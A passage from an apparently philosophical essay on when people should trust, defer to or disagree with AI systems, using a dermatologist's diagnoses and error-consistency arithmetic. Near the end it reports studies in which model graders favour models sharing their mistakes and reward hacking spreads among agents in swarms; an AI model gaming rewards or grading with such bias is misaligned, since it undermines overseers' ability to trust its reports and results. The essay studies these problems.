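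Checking that the formal statement means what people think it means is harder. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from definitions, but not that the definitions describe the intended problem. For example, a reader who overlooked the outside force in the Navier–Stokes theorem would believe a stronger result than the one OpenAI proved in September. Mathematicians have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Ann has to trust those mathematicians or learn enough to read the statement and definitions herself.

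She also needs to know that the check took place. In the January 2026 discussion *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked about an earlier claim to have a Lean proof that the equations are well behaved. Another participant replied that the promised Lean file had not appeared. Anyone with the software could have used the file to repeat the check, but without it readers had only the claimant's word.

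Checking therefore replaces trust in a large and poorly understood system with trust in a small program, a short statement and the reader's own understanding. Trust in the checker can rest on its record, since mathematicians have used proof checkers for years, or on knowing how it works. On Burge's view of computer proof, mathematicians would not need the checker's record as a premise. The checker doesn't have to resemble Ann in any of these cases, although she still has to trust her own eyes and reasoning when she reads the theorem.

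Checking is most useful when it is much easier than finding the answer, as it was with the Jacobian counterexample. Answers to many practical questions are harder to check. Ann can run a program that a model has written, but she may not think of the input that makes it fail. She can confirm that a cited article exists, but she has to read it to learn whether it supports the claim. The only sure way to check whether the station's north exit is open is to walk there, and by then she no longer needs the machine's answer.

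## Agreement and disagreement between people and machines

When Ann can't check a machine's answer, she may still have her own opinion to compare it with. If the two conflict, she has to decide which to keep. If they match, she will probably feel surer, but whether that is justified depends on how much the machine's mistakes overlap with hers.

### Foley's rule for conflicts

Suppose Ann, a dermatologist, examines a mole and thinks it is harmless, but a diagnostic system classifies a photograph of it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Foley has a rule for such conflicts between people. Ben's opinion normally gives Ann a prima facie reason to share it, but if she already holds the opposite opinion, the conflict defeats that reason. She should then defer to him only if she has special reasons to think he is in a better position to judge, such as that he has more training or has seen evidence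 she hasn't.

The rule makes sense because Ann trusted Ben on the basis of her trust in her own opinions, and it would be odd if that were enough to overturn one of them. But the rule also means that once they disagree, Ben's similarity to Ann no longer gives her a reason to believe him. She needs special reasons to defer to him, just as she does with the system. If biopsies show that the system classifies 90 per cent of such moles correctly and Ann only 80 per cent, she has a special reason to defer to the system that doesn't depend on similarity.

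Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, defends a similar rule but rejects Foley's argument for trusting strangers. She distinguishes weak deference, in which Ann accepts an answer to a question on which she had no firm opinion, from strong deference, in which Ann gives up a firm opinion for someone else's. Weak deference requires evidence that the other person is an expert on the subject, and strong deference requires evidence that they are more expert than Ann. Fricker thinks people get this evidence by using their faculties to learn about the world, including who is reliable about what, and seldom need to compare anyone with themselves. If so, Ann can learn that a system is good at classifying moles in much the same way she would learn this about a colleague.

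When the system and Ann disagree, how strongly its record supports it depends on whether its mistakes are like hers. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 1,000 moles the system will get about 180 right that Ann gets wrong, and Ann will get about 80 right that the system gets wrong. The system is therefore right in 69 per cent of their disagreements, well below its usual 90 per cent. If their error consistency is 0.5, the figures are 115 and 15, and the system is right in 88 per cent of disagreements. A more accurate system that errs like Ann seldom fails where she succeeds, so when it contradicts her, it has usually avoided one of her mistakes. If the two are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, however similar their mistakes are.

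### Enoch on treating oneself as an instrument

These calculations treat Ann as an instrument with a known error rate. In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), the philosopher David Enoch argues that people cannot and should not think of themselves as mere "truthometers", devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, reconstructs the argument for disagreements between equals. In a slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

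1. Ann cannot form or revise any belief without relying on how things seem to her.
2. She must therefore rely on how things seem to her when she judges Ben's reliability.
3. So a large part of her evidence about him is how often he has been right as she sees it.
4. When he contradicts her, it seems to her that he has made a mistake, which is some evidence that he is less reliable than she thought.

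Enoch concludes that Ann should come to trust Ben somewhat less than herself, unless she has a specific reason not to, such as being drunk. Her reason for trusting him less is that he thinks the mole is dangerous when, as far as she can tell, it is harmless. Their disagreement alone would count equally against both of them.

Lee accepts that people can't avoid relying on their own perspective, but argues that Ann can see from her own perspective that she makes mistakes too. She can also see that Ben thinks she is wrong, on grounds that look as good to him as hers do to her. If she previously considered him as reliable as herself, she has no more reason to blame him for the disagreement than to blame herself. On Lee's view, Enoch's conclusion holds only for the very few people who don't recognise that they are fallible or that the other person thinks they are wrong.

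Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which says that people should give an equal's conclusions the same weight as their own. He argues that denying it leads to absurdity. Suppose two dermatologists, Ann and Ben, disagree about 50 moles. If Ann may count most of these disagreements as Ben's mistakes, she can conclude that she is the better dermatologist without a single biopsy. The equal weight view is one of a family of conciliatory views. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, these views have had a largely negative reception, partly because critics such as Enoch think they rest on false principles.

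When a diagnostic system has a good record, who is right in a single disagreement matters less to Ann's estimate of its reliability. The third step of Enoch's argument is strongest when most of her evidence about the other judge comes from her own verdicts. If biopsies have confirmed 900 of the system's 1,000 past classifications, counting the present disagreement as another mistake lowers its success rate only from 90 to 89.9 per cent. Ann relies on her own eyes to read the biopsy reports, but not on her opinions about moles. Enoch's argument has more force on questions like Gibbard's, about when resentment makes sense, because there is no independent check like a biopsy. If a system regularly disagreed with Ann on such questions, it would look less and less reliable to her even if it was right.

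Ann also has practical reasons to treat herself partly as an instrument. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people who did badly on tests greatly overestimated how well they had done. To know whether a system is better than she is, Ann needs a record of her own diagnoses as well as the system's. Enoch can accept this, since he says only that people are not *just* truthometers, and someone still has to decide what the two records show.

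### Machines as second opinions

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis often ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether an AI system could take the colleague's place. They think two qualified doctors who disagree are peers and should give each other's views equal weight. The doctor in charge makes the final decision, but must justify dismissing the second opinion. Normally the two exchange reasons. A colleague might point out a mole's irregular border, the first doctor might reply that it has looked the same for ten years, and one of them might change their mind.

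Kempt and Nagel think Ann can't have this kind of exchange with a diagnostic system. It doesn't respond to her reasons, and if she adjusts its settings until the result seems sensible, she is only confirming her own opinion. Some methods estimate which features of a case most influenced a system's output. Kempt and Nagel argue that doctors have to interpret these estimates using their own assumptions, so the estimates are useful evidence but not the system's reasons. If Ann and the system disagree, she can neither confirm its diagnosis nor properly explain why she rejects it.

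The lack of a reply is less of a problem with today's language models, which can discuss a diagnosis and revise it when a doctor raises a good point. A model's explanation may draw Ann's attention to the irregular border, which she can examine herself, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI system contradicts the doctor in charge, the doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor. If the system agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. They defend the rule by analogy with a case in which a colleague with an excellent record gives a doctor, Ann, a conflicting diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. They say Ann should not be allowed simply to adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

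The analogy supports a conclusion about responsibility but not about belief. The colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be correct, so Ann would be foolish to ignore it. Foley's argument applies in the same way to a stranger's private diary. Ann may still have to ask another doctor before she operates, because the patient is entitled to a decision that someone can explain and answer for.

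The rule can also make diagnoses less accurate if the system is much better than the doctors. Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', and two doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time with an error consistency of 0.5. Out of 1,000 cases, the system will correctly contradict the first doctor 190 times, but in 114 of those cases the second doctor will make the same mistake as the first. If the second doctor's opinion settles every conflict, the final diagnosis is right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the system alone. Kempt and Nagel accept that accuracy is a reason to use these systems, but think that the need for someone to be responsible can outweigh it. That may be right, but more patients would be misdiagnosed as a result.

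### Authority and preemption

If a system is reliable enough, Ann might do best to adopt its answers without weighing them against her own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski gives a condition for when this is justified, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She says that someone is an authority for Ann on a question if Ann conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach a belief that will survive her own careful reflection by adopting theirs than by working out the answer herself. Under Zagzebski's preemption thesis, the fact that the authority holds the belief then replaces Ann's other reasons for and against it, rather than adding to them. Zagzebski argues that deferring in this way is compatible with intellectual autonomy, because conscientious people who govern themselves will sometimes see that they should defer.

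Zagzebski's condition for authority requires only a judgment about which method will serve Ann better, and a good track record seems to be enough for that. Zagzebski even counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, although they lack the desire for truth on which her argument for trusting strangers relied. Similarity can still contribute to the judgment when Ann has no track record to consult.

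However, the condition concerns whether a belief will survive reflection, and a record only shows how often a source has been right. Ann might keep doubting a correct diagnosis because nobody can explain it to her, or remain satisfied with a false one because it came with a fluent explanation. Zagzebski would say that surviving conscientious reflection is the best sign of truth a person has. For moles, though, a biopsy is a better sign, and a conscientious person would presumably give it more weight than her own satisfaction.

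Whether Ann should also let the system's answer replace her reasons depends on whether she can tell when it is wrong. In the earlier case, the system is right about 900 moles in 1,000, Ann is right about 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right 900 times. If she overrules it in 40 of their 260 disagreements, chosen more or less at random, she will be right about 885 times. But if she overrules it only when the patient's history contains something the photograph can't show, and she is right in 30 of those 40 cases, she will be right 920 times. Preemption would prevent these corrections, but it would also protect her from making worse ones if she only imagined that she could tell the cases apart.

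*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" to authority and argues that it has problematic results. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points out a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then taking its word. Ann can reduce the tension by setting aside her reasons about the mole but keeping her reasons about the system. But these reasons can be hard to separate. If the system classifies an obvious ink stain as melanoma, Ann's reason for thinking it is ink is also a reason to think the system isn't working properly on this photograph.

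Elga's account of complete deference handles extra evidence better. If Ann treats an adviser as what Elga calls a guru, she should believe what she expects the adviser would conclude if it also had her extra evidence. With a human colleague, she can often guess how the patient's history would change his mind, because she knows how it changes hers. She may not know how the history would affect a system that takes only photographs as input, or whether the question makes sense. Similarity therefore helps Ann even if the system has the better record, because she needs to predict how an adviser would respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

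Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. On a standard model, authorities have beliefs and intentionally tell them to laypeople. AI systems seem to have neither beliefs nor intentions, but Rico Hauswald argues in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025) that some could still count as authorities. In "Experts or Authorities?" (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that even a very accurate system can't be a genuine expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. In their view, though, a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

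Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. This requirement would also exclude Zagzebski's thermometers, so Mizrahi must have a more demanding kind of authority in mind. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* objects to Hauswald and others revising concepts designed for people, or inventing new ones, to fit AI, and argues that this does little to answer the important questions.

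That objection seems fair for Ann's question, since calling the system an authority doesn't show how often it is right. Ferrario and his co-authors' point about understanding could still affect what she does. A dermatologist who understands skin disease may notice that a rash is unfamiliar and say so, whereas a system without that understanding may assign it to one of the categories it was trained on. Its accuracy on common conditions wouldn't reveal this, but testers could find out by including rare conditions and letting the system decline to answer. They wouldn't first have to decide whether it understands anything.

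### What agreement is worth

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor needs to do nothing more when a system confirms their diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the burden of proof is the same whether a doctor agrees or disagrees with the system. Whether agreement is enough depends on why the doctor and the system agree.

Suppose Ann and the system each judge 80 per cent of moles correctly, and each says only "harmless" or "melanoma". If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 64 per cent of moles and both wrong on 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time (0.64 / 0.68). The table shows the results for 1,000 moles as Ann's and the system's mistakes overlap more. The last column applies the rule of disagreement, with a second doctor who is also right 80 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

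| Error consistency | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance that a shared answer is right | Accuracy under the rule of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 120 | 160 | 86% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the system is as accurate as before but useless as a second opinion. Its diagnoses never differ from Ann's, so nobody consults the second doctor, and Ann is wrong as often as she would be alone. The 200 shared mistakes are also the hardest to discover, because each one looks like a confirmed diagnosis.

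This complicates the argument from similarity, because the likeness that gives Ann a reason to trust a judge she knows nothing else about also makes that judge's agreement weaker evidence. If Ben is exactly like Ann, Foley's argument gives her the strongest reason it can to trust him. This helps when he has examined the mole and she hasn't. But if they both judge the same photograph and always make the same mistakes, his agreement adds nothing to her own opinion. Relying on it would be like buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its reports were true, an example from Wittgenstein.

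Agreement can be even stronger evidence than in the first row if the judges tend to make mistakes on different moles. If two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and never make a mistake on the same mole, they agree on 600 moles out of 1,000 and are right about all of them. Ann might therefore want a second judge that is good at the task but unlike her, and an AI system could be a better choice than a colleague who went to the same medical school.

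In practice, agreement between a person and a machine may be only slightly better evidence than agreement between two people. If every judge is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes overlap as much as Wolff and colleagues found with pictures, an answer shared by two people (error consistency 0.43) would be right about 87 per cent of the time, and one shared by a person and OpenCLIP (0.28) about 89 per cent. Similar minds don't share all their mistakes, partly because some are momentary lapses and partly because people look at different things. If Ann and Ben examine a patient separately, they may notice different symptoms even if they reason identically.

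Minds that work differently can also share mistakes if one copies the other. If one of two equally accurate judges copies the other on half the cases, that is enough to give them an error consistency of 0.5. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, expect some doctors to look at the system's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They think systems that respond only after the doctor has given a diagnosis, along with appeals to doctors' ethics, could prevent this. Without such precautions, a hospital could pair doctors with a system that works nothing like a human mind and still get only the weak confirmation in the middle row of the table.

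### Models that share mistakes

Someone who doubts one model's answer might ask several others. Agreement among the models is good evidence only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and models have a lot in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 language models made the same mistakes, using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models assessed job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options and models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they would match 33 per cent of the time.

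Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them with different architectures. Choosing models from several companies is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Some of the overlap may come from the questions rather than the models, since a question with one very tempting wrong answer would mislead many judges, including people.

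Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with an extension of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which is roughly what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. If strong models share their remaining mistakes, asking another strong model is a poor way to find those mistakes.

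Goel and colleagues also studied using one language model to supervise another. When a model graded other models' answers, it gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for their accuracy, much as a fallible human scorer would. In a separate experiment, they trained stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the weaker ones had different knowledge. Both results suggest that a supervisor should differ from the model it supervises, although it must also be good enough to recognise mistakes.

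Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose *n* equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions and every pair has an error consistency of *r*. The share of them that get a question right then varies as much as it would among

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. If *r* is 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones by this measure, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Ann might be impressed to see a hundred models agree that a mole is harmless, but she would have learned little more than she could from two unrelated judges.

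The calculation assumes that each model answers separately, but many AI systems now work in teams and see one another's output. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That experiment concerned cheating rather than mistaken beliefs, but it shows that agents can influence one another's conduct, so a team may give a unanimous answer because one agent influenced the rest. Ann can avoid this by asking each model separately and hiding the others' answers, but that won't remove the mistakes the models share because of their training.
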